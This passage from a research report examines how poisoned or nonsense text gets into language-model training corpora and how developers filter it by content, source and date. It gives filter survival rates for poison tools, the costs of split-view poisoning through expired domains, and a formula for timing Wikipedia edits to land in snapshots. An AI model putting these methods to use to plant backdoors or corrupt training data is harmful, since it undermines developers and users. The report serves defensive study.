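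The researchers then looked for the same text in FineWeb, Hugging Face's filtered corpus. Its snapshots stop in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, but by then Common Crawl had captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze. The researchers searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two snapshots, in which Common Crawl had captured 36 of those pages, and found one maze page. It included a phrase about "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it English with 98.5% confidence. One nonsense page will not harm a model, but it shows that such text can pass through a real pipeline into a corpus that people use.

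To get better statistics, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected or generated about 2,000 documents from each tool and ran them through copies of the pipelines used to build three open corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. The pages of Iocaine, a second tarpit, contain little more than titles and links.

| Text | Survived FineWeb | Survived C4 | Survived DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
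| Nepenthes, built from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's prose survived more often than ordinary pages in two of the three pipelines, largely because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. Most of the prose that the filters did remove failed a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. Poison Fountain tends to imitate technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, so the rule removed its prose for that style rather than for being poisoned. Genuine documentation failed the rule even more often.

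Small changes in format greatly affected how many pages passed the filter. The researchers rebuilt the page design of a third tarpit, written by a blogger, and filled it with generated nonsense. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages, but only 16.4% when the researchers removed the full stops at the ends of paragraphs.

Classifiers trained to recognise quality did no better. DCLM's classifier, which was also trained on helpful answers, scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's prose above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. The full DCLM pipeline still rejected the prose, but only because of its other steps. A perplexity check would not have caught it either, because the prose was more predictable than FineWeb's text, with a median perplexity of 31 compared with 42.

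Code passed the filters most easily. The pipeline behind StarCoder2, an open model for programming, accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Three people checked a sample by hand and found errors in 66.5% of the poisoned code before filtering and 65.2% of what the filter kept, so filtering barely changed the error rate. The researchers did not train a model on any of the poisoned code, and their test assumes that somebody uploads it to public repositories, where StarCoder2's developers collected their code.

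A language model could read each document and look for mistakes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried six models with the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the humans agreed with one another at 0.92, and the models agreed with the humans at between 0.16 and 0.57. Better models will presumably close some of this gap, but reading every page of a trillion-token corpus with a strong model would still be expensive. A checker that looks for errors would also pass a poisoned text that contains none.

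### Filtering for a known subject

Filters work much better when the developer knows what to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons. They had 24,453 scientific papers that experts had already labelled as examples of that subject, and a larger set on harmless biology.

Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from the labelled papers. Documents containing two or more of the terms go to the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which determines whether they are dropped. The blocklist takes little computation and clears more than 90% of documents without the classifier, so the whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A stricter version of the filter left out the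 classifier and dropped every document that the blocklist flagged.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens richer in science and instructions. They measured the unwanted knowledge with a public set of questions, first showing the model the answer options and then scoring each answer separately, which makes guessing harder. Random guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

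| Filter | Share of documents removed | Unwanted knowledge, options shown | Unwanted knowledge, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 8.4% of web text, 9.4% of final text | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist alone, with the classifier added for the final text | 8.4% of web text, 5.0% of final text | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

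On the harder version of the test, the filtered models scored close to chance, and their general ability barely changed. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. EleutherAI, the nonprofit that led the work, writes in a shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*, that this surprised the team and that filtering too little now seems a more common danger than filtering too much. The effect was also fairly durable. After further training on 300 million tokens of the forbidden subject, the filtered models still did worse on it than the unfiltered one. They could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

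Anthropic's version of the experiment covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of classifier and chose a small language model fine-tuned on examples of harmful and harmless text. Filtering lowered the trained model's score on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's above-chance score (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). Scores on general tests did not drop significantly. Chen and colleagues did not report what share of the text they removed.

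Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents at the start, so they tested their classifiers on examples that language models had written. The best performer was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, working from written instructions. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the invented ones. The filter failed even though its makers knew the subject and nobody was trying to evade it, so a good score on invented examples of poison is weak evidence that a filter will catch real poison.

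Both experiments depend on being able to describe the target in advance. Blocklists are built from terms and classifiers from examples, and thousands of papers on weapons biology supply both. These papers use standard vocabulary because they are written for colleagues to understand. A poisoner, by contrast, can choose any subject and any trigger, and can test the text against the public filters before publishing it.

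Developers can also tolerate fewer misses when filtering out poisoned pages than when filtering out a technical subject. If a filter misses 2% of the usual literature on a subject, the model will probably learn little of it, but missing 2% of poisoned pages may still let a backdoor through.

Filtering does not always work, even when the developer can describe what to remove. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text, and their models did not become reliably harder to push into toxic or harmful answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) suggest in the conference version of *Deep Ignorance* that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a small part of its training text, but not for general tendencies, which it can pick up almost anywhere. On this account, a developer who could recognise the few hundred documents containing a backdoor's trigger could easily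 prevent the backdoor by deleting them, because a model can learn it only from those documents. Once somebody discovers the trigger, the developer can add it to a blocklist, but that does nothing for a model that has already trained on the text.

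## Does knowing the source make a text trustworthy?

A developer who can't tell from a page's text whether it is poisoned can look at who published it instead. Provenance is the record of where a text came from and who has held or changed it since. Filtering by provenance means deciding which publishers to trust, and there are far fewer publishers than pages.

The simplest way to filter by source is with a list of sites. A blocklist drops pages from the sites on it, and the Dolma 3 pipeline uses one for spam and adult sites. A blocklist would work against the Pravda network only until the network's owners registered new domain names. An allowlist is much stricter because it keeps only pages from approved sites. But both kinds of list identify a publisher by its web address, and an address can stay on a list after its owner or content has changed.

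### Corpora built from known collections

Some developers avoid most of the open web and build a corpus from named collections, such as libraries, court archives and scientific repositories. They do this mainly for copyright reasons, not security, but the origin of their text is also much better documented.

The largest of these corpora is *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1.998 trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, ranging from digitised books and newspapers to financial filings and program code. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains eight terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources. The table compares the sizes of the main openly licensed corpora with the amount of text used to train recent models, using token counts from Langlais and colleagues.

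| Corpus or models | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Open License Corpus | 0.23 trillion |
| Common Pile | About 1 trillion |
| KL3M, mostly US government documents | 1.2 trillion |
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion |
| Models documented by 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 | 14 to 36 trillion |

Common Corpus could therefore supply between 6% and 14% of the text one of these models used. A developer can make up some of the difference by repeating text. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on the Common Pile, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion, repeating some sources up to 16 times. The 1-trillion-token model beat older models of the same size and training budget, such as the first Llama, on more than half of the tests. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both Common Pile models on most tests.

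Copyright researchers already deal with false provenance. People often repost somebody else's work under an open licence they had no right to grant, a practice Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". The team left several well-known datasets out of its collection because it couldn't be confident that the copyright holders had supplied the licences. It searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for web pages with a Creative Commons marker, but on many of them the marker applied only to a single photograph. The team then checked the 1,000 domains with the most text by hand and kept only those where the licence covered all the content. It also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand.

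The records can still have gaps. Kandpal and colleagues criticise Common Corpus for not keeping full licence details for every document and for using OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers that has known licensing errors. Langlais and colleagues, who built Common Corpus, report that the vast majority of it has both a source address and a licence.

Even an accurate licence only establishes who may copy a text. The Common Pile includes Stack Exchange answers, comments from the code-hosting site GitHub, and Wikipedia. Almost anyone can post on these sites, and whatever they post automatically gets an open licence, so an attacker could get text into the corpus without owning a website. Old court judgments and parliamentary debates are much safer because outsiders can't add to them.

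### When a web address changes hands

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how cheaply an attacker can take over web addresses that a dataset's users trust. They studied ten image datasets. The maintainers of such datasets usually publish a list of addresses, most often with captions, because storing and sharing the images themselves would be expensive or legally risky. Each user then downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes years later.

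In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content at a web address after the maintainer has put the address on the list. The maintainer saw a harmless picture there, but later users download the attacker's. The simplest way to gain control of an address is to wait until the owner stops paying for the domain name, because anyone can then register it.

The researchers looked up every domain in the ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. The table shows eight of the datasets.

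| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
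| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (roughly 41,000) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000) for a year. Older datasets are generally easier to poison because more of their domains have expired. This pattern looks somewhat stronger in the last column than it is, since the older datasets are also smaller and the same budget buys a larger share. COYO-700M doesn't fit the trend, probably because its makers took nearly a year to collect it. On the day of its release, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

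Carlini and colleagues tested whether so little control was enough by training an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced some images but kept the captions. Each attack replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attacks made the model mislabel a chosen picture in six of ten attempts, and made a filter for explicit images flag a harmless one in nine of ten.

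They also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged incoming requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M, only one sizeable domain had both a new owner and different images, and the new owner was a speculator showing an advertisement.

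Common Crawl is less exposed to people who buy domains to change their content, because it stores the text it captures. A buyer can't alter an old snapshot but can change what the next crawl captures, and a filter that accepts the domain by name will let the new text through. Such a filter can also let through comments posted under a trusted newspaper's article, because they come from the newspaper's address.

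Split-view poisoning is a particular danger for developers who choose an old dataset to avoid recent contamination. If the dataset is a list of web addresses from 2018, developers get whatever those sites publish on the day of the download.

### What a hash proves

The defence against split-view poisoning uses a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file. The usual function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits whatever the file's length. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find another file with the same one. When the dataset's maintainer collects a file, they publish its hash next to its address. A user who later downloads the file from that address computes its hash and discards the file if the two hashes differ.

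Matching hashes prove that the user has the same bytes as the maintainer, but not that those bytes were harmless, who wrote them, or when. If an attacker replaced the file before the maintainer computed the hash, the poisoned copy would pass the check. This could also happen if the maintainer added a hash years after the dataset's release and computed it from a new download. Showing when a text existed also requires a trusted timestamp.

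A hash also has to cover the content that will be used for training, and someone has to check it. One version of the LAION data included hashes of each address and caption but not of the image, so an attacker could swap the image without changing the hashes. PubFig and FaceScrub did include hashes of the images, but when Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download scripts for each dataset, only one of the six verified them.

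The main drawback of checking hashes is that the check rejects harmless changes as well as attacks. If a site owner resizes or recompresses an image, its bytes change and its hash no longer matches. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would throw away nearly two-thirds of the surviving images. It would probably reject at least as large a share of web text, because a page can change whenever its owner updates a menu or a copyright notice. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes slightly, would save many of the images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that keeps the same perceptual hash.

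After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, SHA-256 hashes of the images were added to six of the ten datasets: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional too, because many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

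The conference's reviewers objected that the attack exposes no new security flaw because it works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that those protections were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. The reviewers have a point about novelty, but the three later datasets suggest that the warning was still necessary.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

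Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers generally train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, publishes these snapshots on a schedule. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot program copies it. Editors may soon revert the change, but it stays in that snapshot permanently.

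When Carlini and colleagues studied the process in 2022, the foundation made snapshots of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copied articles in order of their identification numbers, which took nearly a day. Because the speed was similar each time, an attacker could estimate when a program would reach article i from the previous snapshot:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

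t₀ is when the current snapshot starts, which the foundation announces, and the bracketed term is how long the previous snapshot took to reach the article. The researchers estimated that this would time the edit to within an hour of the right moment on average. About 32% of reverted edits had lasted longer than an hour.

A malicious edit can fail by arriving after the program has copied the article, or so early that an editor removes it first. The researchers estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into a snapshot if they were timed to best balance these two risks. They made no edits themselves. Their estimate is cautious about timing, since it counts an edit as late whenever it might have been, but it leaves out Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on abusive accounts. At 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot would take about 3,800 malicious edits within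 a day, which somebody would probably notice.

Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found higher success rates than for English in 22 of them. The median rate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so the timing of the copy is easier to predict. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

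Carlini and colleagues suggested two defences, one of which was for the foundation to copy articles in random order so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit them. They calculated that spreading the snapshot randomly over 24 hours would protect about 90% of the articles, since editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. That leaves about 10% exposed, which is oddly more than the 6.5% in the estimate of the attack itself. The two figures rest on different assumptions, so randomising may still help, but the calculation doesn't show by how much.

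Alternatively, the foundation could hold each snapshot back and apply corrections before releasing it. Moderators made half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would cut the surviving vandalism to about a fifth. The foundation would have to accept corrections only from trusted moderators, or an attacker could use the delay to delete good text. These figures cover only the edits that somebody eventually reverted, and a delay wouldn't catch an edit that nobody noticed.

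Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. The foundation has since rebuilt its snapshots and added SHA-256 hashes, according to its engineers' task log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). The hashes let a user check that a file has downloaded correctly, but they can't detect a malicious edit that was in the file from the start. In January 2026 the foundation also moved from two snapshots a month to one, which gives an attacker fewer opportunities (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). Neither plan includes a random order or a review delay, although the new system may have made the 2022 timing estimates obsolete.

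Developers can also add their own delay. The foundation's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, gives each revision a probability that editors will revert it. Its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that cautious users wait for the next revision when that probability is high.

None of these measures stops an edit that editors are happy to keep. Researchers at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning studied additions about animal welfare by a group called Pro-Animal Wikipedians. The edits were factual, followed Wikipedia's policies and survived ordinary review. *Small edits, large models* (2026) documents their influence on language models. "Poison" would be a strange word for accurate edits, but an organised group can evidently use a trusted source to influence a model without breaking its rules.

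### What governments recommend

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encourages defence contractors, federal bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice, but doesn't require anyone to follow it.

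The agencies recommend using authoritative sources wherever possible and recording data's path through an AI system. They want the record to be append-only, so that nobody can quietly rewrite an earlier entry, and whoever changes the data to sign the new version. A hash shows that a file has not changed, and a digital signature adds a responsible party by showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file. Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop training if the check fails.

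These measures protect data well once a developer has it, but they are less useful for showing that it was clean when it arrived. For lists of web addresses, the NSA and its partners recommend publishing hashes, checking them at download and having maintainers revisit the sites periodically. For Wikipedia and similar collections, they recommend taking snapshots in random order or allowing time for review. They admit that neither approach works for crawled web pages, which have no trusted curator and no approved original to compare with. They also call judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient".

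One alternative is consensus, which means trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the Pravda network already does. The rule would also exclude a true report that only one local newspaper carried. Another recommendation is that organisations that can't vet crawled data properly avoid it until there are better ways to establish trust. Few developers of general-purpose models could do that, because only 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed text are available.

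The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but this did little against the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues later tested.

### Who source lists leave out

Lists of accepted sites favour large publishers because somebody has to check each entry. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues kept crawled text only from the 1,000 domains they had checked, so they left out other sites, such as small blogs, even if their open licences were genuine. In a comparison of small models trained on equal amounts of text, the Common Pile model did well on scientific knowledge, but it did significantly worse than a FineWeb model on common-sense tests. The researchers think one reason may be that the Common Pile contains little from personal blogs or about hobbies and sport.

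Restrictive licences and blocked crawlers exclude some of the better sites as well. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. They compared Common Corpus with FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. A developer who switches from the open web to curated collections therefore gets mostly different text rather than a cleaner selection of the same text.

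Developers have fewer sources to choose from in smaller languages. Common Corpus is unusually multilingual, but it has at least 10 billion tokens in only nine languages. For other languages, developers will probably need Wikipedia and the open web, where poison may be harder to keep out. Graf and colleagues point out that when a language has little text online, an attacker needs to write less to make up a large share of it.

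New authors are at a disadvantage in every language. Most public-domain books are old, and in the United States the Common Pile's book collections draw largely on works from before 1929. A list of accepted sites can't include sites created after the list. Developers can add sites as they prove reliable, but an honest author may wait years for that, and an attacker can skip the wait by buying an expired domain already on the list.

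## Which date does a date filter read?

A date filter can keep a page by an unknown author if the page is old enough, but one page can have several dates. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu*, a selection of the most educational pages in FineWeb, contains an editorial about housing discrimination from the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. The editorial's web address includes the date 19 January 1990, but the name of the Common Crawl file that holds it shows that the crawler saved it in May 2013. A historian who knew when Palm Beach County took up the issue could also estimate the date from the text. With a cutoff at the end of 2000, a filter would keep the editorial if it used the date in the address but drop it if it used the crawl date.

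The date in the address is a declared date, which is one given in a document or its catalogue entry, or by its publisher. A capture date is when a crawler or archive recorded a copy. An inferred date is estimated from the document's wording and the events it mentions.

| Kind of date | Who sets it | Where to find it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | Author, publisher, web server or librarian | Byline, page metadata, web address, copyright line, server header, catalogue entry | Nothing by itself |
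| Capture | Crawler or archive | Crawl record, archive index | The text existed by then, if the archive is sound |
| Inferred | Whoever analyses the text | Nowhere, until somebody works it out | The text is no older than the latest event it reports |

There were no public websites in January 1990, so the newspaper must have put the editorial online later. The declared date may well be right for the words, but the crawl record can't show whether anybody changed them before 2013.

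### What each date proves

Let c be the time when a text first existed in its present wording, and T the cutoff. The filter should keep the text only if c ≤ T.

A crawler can't save a text that doesn't exist yet, so a copy captured at time s shows that c ≤ s. If s is no later than T, then c ≤ T and the filter can safely keep the text. If s is later than T, the capture doesn't show whether c ≤ T, because the text may have been online for years before the crawler found it. This reasoning assumes that the archive recorded the right time and that nobody has altered the stored copy since.

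A declared date is a claim about the value of c, and is only as reliable as the person or program that supplied it.

Inferred dates give a limit in the other direction. If a text reports an event that happened at time e, then c ≥ e, and the filter can drop the text if e is later than T. An inferred date can't show that a text is early enough, because a page that mentions nothing after T could still be a new page about an old event, such as the Battle of Waterloo. The filter must also distinguish reported events from forecasts, since a text from 2015 may contain forecasts for 2030.

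Estimates from wording alone are also rough. Kokoshko and Jäschke (2026), in *Ancient GeoCities*, studied pages from GeoCities, a free web-hosting service that ran from 1994 to 2009. They removed the stated dates from a sample of 100,000 pages and asked a language model, Qwen3-30B, when each page was created. After they discarded any year outside the service's lifetime, the model's answers differed from the stated dates by 3.2 years on average. If the pages were spread evenly over those 16 years, always guessing the midpoint would be off by about four years on average. Some of the error may come from the stated dates, which nobody had verified. A newer model would probably do better, but its estimate of c would still not be an upper limit on c.

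### Declared dates in practice

Most pages Pew sampled had no publication date in their HTML. Kokoshko and Jäschke searched the text of 55.6 million GeoCities pages for copyright years and phrases such as "last updated", and found a usable date on 5.3%. Only 0.24% had a phrase like "first posted", which gives the date a filter would ideally use.

A web server can also send a date with the page, in a header called Last-Modified. As http.dev's *Last-Modified* explains, browsers use it to check whether a saved copy is still current. It gives the time of the latest change according to the server, so it is the publisher's claim even though a program generates it. About 87% of the GeoCities pages had this header. On pages that also had a date in the text, the two dates agreed to within a year 59% of the time. When they disagreed, the header was nearly always later, presumably because owners had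 kept editing their pages. A filter that used the header would therefore have dropped some old pages, which is a fairly harmless mistake.

On the modern web the header is much less informative. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found it in about 17% of successful responses. Across 7.4 million pages captured on two days in September 2023, Thompson found that the header matched the time of the crawler's visit exactly for 53% and to within three seconds for 70%. This is probably because many servers assemble a page when someone requests it and report that time as the last change, so an article from 2003 can have a header dated 2023.

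For text older than the web, developers have to take dates from library catalogues. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a 54-billion-token corpus from text dated 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from books that Harvard's library had digitised. A catalogue gives the date of the printed book, but the digital file can contain later additions. The researchers had to remove ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, notes about donors and even web addresses from the text.

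### Capture dates in practice

Common Crawl publishes an index with a line for each page it has fetched, giving the address, a 14-digit time, a hash of the content and the location of the stored copy. Thompson looks up a technical specification whose line begins with 20210613173657, or 17:36:57 on 13 June 2021. Unlike a byline, the hash connects that time to a particular sequence of bytes.

These records can contain honest mistakes. Common Crawl has published a correction saying that in some crawls from 2016 to 2019, the recorded fetch time may be wrong for robots.txt files, in which site owners tell crawlers what to avoid. The correction doesn't concern ordinary pages, but software records their capture times too.

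The date an address was first captured can also be mistaken for the date its text was first captured. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried to find out how old the text in C4 was. They couldn't use C4's own capture dates, because it comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. Instead, for a million of its addresses, they looked up when the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves web pages, had first recorded the address. By this measure, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and a smaller group was 10 to 20 years old. The Archive had no record of about 35% of C4's addresses.

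This is a sensible way to estimate the age of a corpus but would be a poor filter, because an early record of an address proves only that some page was there at the time. To show that the text is equally old, the developer has to open the archived copy and compare the wording.

### How DatedGPT uses capture dates

In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They wanted to test how well a model can predict share prices from old news headlines when it has not read what happened next. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and did about as well on general tests as other models of its size.

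Every document in FineWeb-Edu has a capture date. The researchers rounded it to the year and filtered by it, which gave them about 100 billion tokens for each of the twelve models. They acknowledge that a page captured in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s. They accept this because the filter still keeps out anything captured after the cutoff year, and a 1990s page in the 2015 model's training data can't contain 2016 share prices.

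The same property would be a serious drawback for other uses. A linguist who treated the 2015 set as a sample of 2015 writing would also count words from much older pages.

The researchers also needed example conversations for instruction tuning. They couldn't use existing collections because present-day people or models had written the answers. For each year, they used a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to turn documents from that year's set into about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. A pair could contain only content from its source document and words from a fixed list of connectives, and a script rejected any that broke this rule. Each pair therefore inherits its source document's capture date. The modern model still influences which questions appear, which a vocabulary check can't prevent, but this seems to leak little present-day information.

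To test the cutoff, Yan and colleagues measured the models' perplexity on company headlines from each quarter. The 2020 model's perplexity rose steadily after 2020, and the other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. This is good evidence that no large body of later news got into the training data, but an average over many headlines would not reveal a handful of late pages.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, use FineWeb in much the same way for larger models, but call its capture dates "publication timestamps". The mistake doesn't weaken the cutoff, because a crawler can only capture a page after its publication. But it could mislead readers about what the models know. For example, the 2013 model was not trained on a page published in 2010 that the crawler first found in 2019.

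### A corpus with several dating rules

Developers who want more than web pages usually have to use more than one date rule. *PIT ≤2022*, a public corpus of 10 billion tokens by the Hugging Face user ichangzii, is meant to contain nothing from after 2022 and uses a different rule for each source.

| Source | Share of tokens | Rule | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 38% | Crawled by the end of 2022 | Capture |
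| DCLM | 25% | Mostly old crawls; drop mentions of 2023 or later | Partly capture, partly inferred |
| The Stack (program code) | 12% | Collected around 2022 | Capture, but approximate |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | 10% | In the public domain, from before 1928 | Declared |
| OpenWebMath | 8% | Stored date no later than 2022 | Depends on what the date records |
| Wikipedia | 7% | Snapshot of March 2022 | Capture |

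The rule for Wikipedia is the strongest, because the whole snapshot existed by a known month. A date of "around 2022" is much weaker, because a collection finished in early 2023 would also fit it. The rule for books relies on publication records, which are very reliable for famous novels, but Gutenberg's volunteers produced the digital files long afterwards, so a modern preface or licence notice could pass the filter along with the novel.

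The documentation says the cutoff depends on datable sources and not on clues in the text, but this is only partly true for the DCLM pages, a quarter of the corpus. They have no date field, so ichangzii examined a sample. Every page with a date in its address was from 2022 or earlier, and 0.8% mentioned 2023 or a later year. A simple text search then removed pages with such mentions. If all the underlying crawls ended by 2022, the capture dates already guarantee the cutoff, and the search only deletes old pages that mentioned a future year. If some crawls were later, the search will miss any new page that doesn't mention 2023 or a later year. Either way, the search adds no proof that the remaining pages are old.

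Because the model trains on the whole corpus, the corpus is only as reliably dated as its worst-dated part. This weakness may be acceptable to someone testing a trading strategy, who mainly needs to keep out later news. If the concern is poison, the sources with the weakest dating rules need the closest checking, because a single late document is most likely to get through there.

### Old versions in new crawls

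A new crawl contains a lot of old text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed this with Wikipedia, where every past version of an article is available. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured the perplexity of each version under several language models. A model predicts familiar text better, so the month with the lowest perplexity indicates which version it mostly learned from. They call that month the model's effective cutoff.

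The training data for RedPajama, an open family of models, includes a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, but the RedPajama model the researchers tested was best at predicting versions from the middle of 2019. To find out why, they searched the training data for text resembling each article. They kept a match if it differed from some version of the article by less than 20% of its characters, and assigned it to the month of the closest version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023, and most of this older text was in the parts of the corpus taken from Common Crawl.

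Much of this text is on other websites, which copy a Wikipedia article and may never update the copy. RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models, left out Wikipedia's own site, but Cheng and colleagues still found copies of its articles in the corpus. They could check their explanation because the training data were public. According to Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), they also applied the method to closed models but could not verify those results.

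Deduplication should have removed most of the repeated versions, but it often failed. Some copies differed only in their spacing or citation numbers, and the tools treated them as separate documents. In another case, deduplication made a model's knowledge older. The developers of the Pile, an earlier open corpus, had deliberately included a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2020 three times. Pythia models trained on the original Pile matched that month closely. Models trained on a deduplicated version matched an earlier date, because removing the extra copies of the snapshot gave older copies from the web more influence.

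Old versions are a nuisance for anyone who wants a model with current knowledge, but they do no harm to a date filter meant to exclude late text. They also show how much a capture date can understate a document's age. A Wikipedia article in a 2023 crawl, for example, may have wording from 2016.

### What a capture-date filter loses

A filter that relies on capture dates discards old text that the crawler first found late, and this can be a lot of text. The Internet Archive made its last large crawl of GeoCities in 2009, shortly before the service closed, when some of the pages were more than ten years old. With a cutoff of 2005, a capture-date filter would reject that entire crawl. Common Crawl only goes back to 2008, so it can't support an earlier cutoff. Its snapshots also cover different parts of the web. Thompson reports an overlap of less than 0.4% between those of August 2019 and September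 2023, so a page can easily be online for years before its first capture.

Removing duplicates can make the loss worse. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) notes that Common Crawl often revisited pages that had not changed. The same text may therefore have capture dates of 2014 and 2023, and only the earlier one is useful for a 2015 cutoff. The Dolma 3 team kept the most recent copy. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) does the same when preparing its collection of 118 million state-media articles for search, which reduces it to 58 million. Keeping the latest version makes sense for a search engine, but it leaves only the late capture date for any date filter applied afterwards.

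FineWeb nearly had this problem. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, starting with the newest, which deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. About 31 billion tokens were left in a snapshot from late 2013, and they were worse than the text that had been removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately because this produced better models. It also preserved early copies, without which a 2013 model like DatedGPT's would have had far less text to learn from.

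A developer can avoid the problem by filtering on date first and removing duplicates afterwards. Another option is to keep the latest copy but give it the earliest capture date in its group. This is safe only for exact duplicates. FineWeb's settings aim to match documents that are at least 75% similar, so a near-duplicate from 2023 could be given a 2014 date even though it contains several new paragraphs.

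### Four documents, three filters

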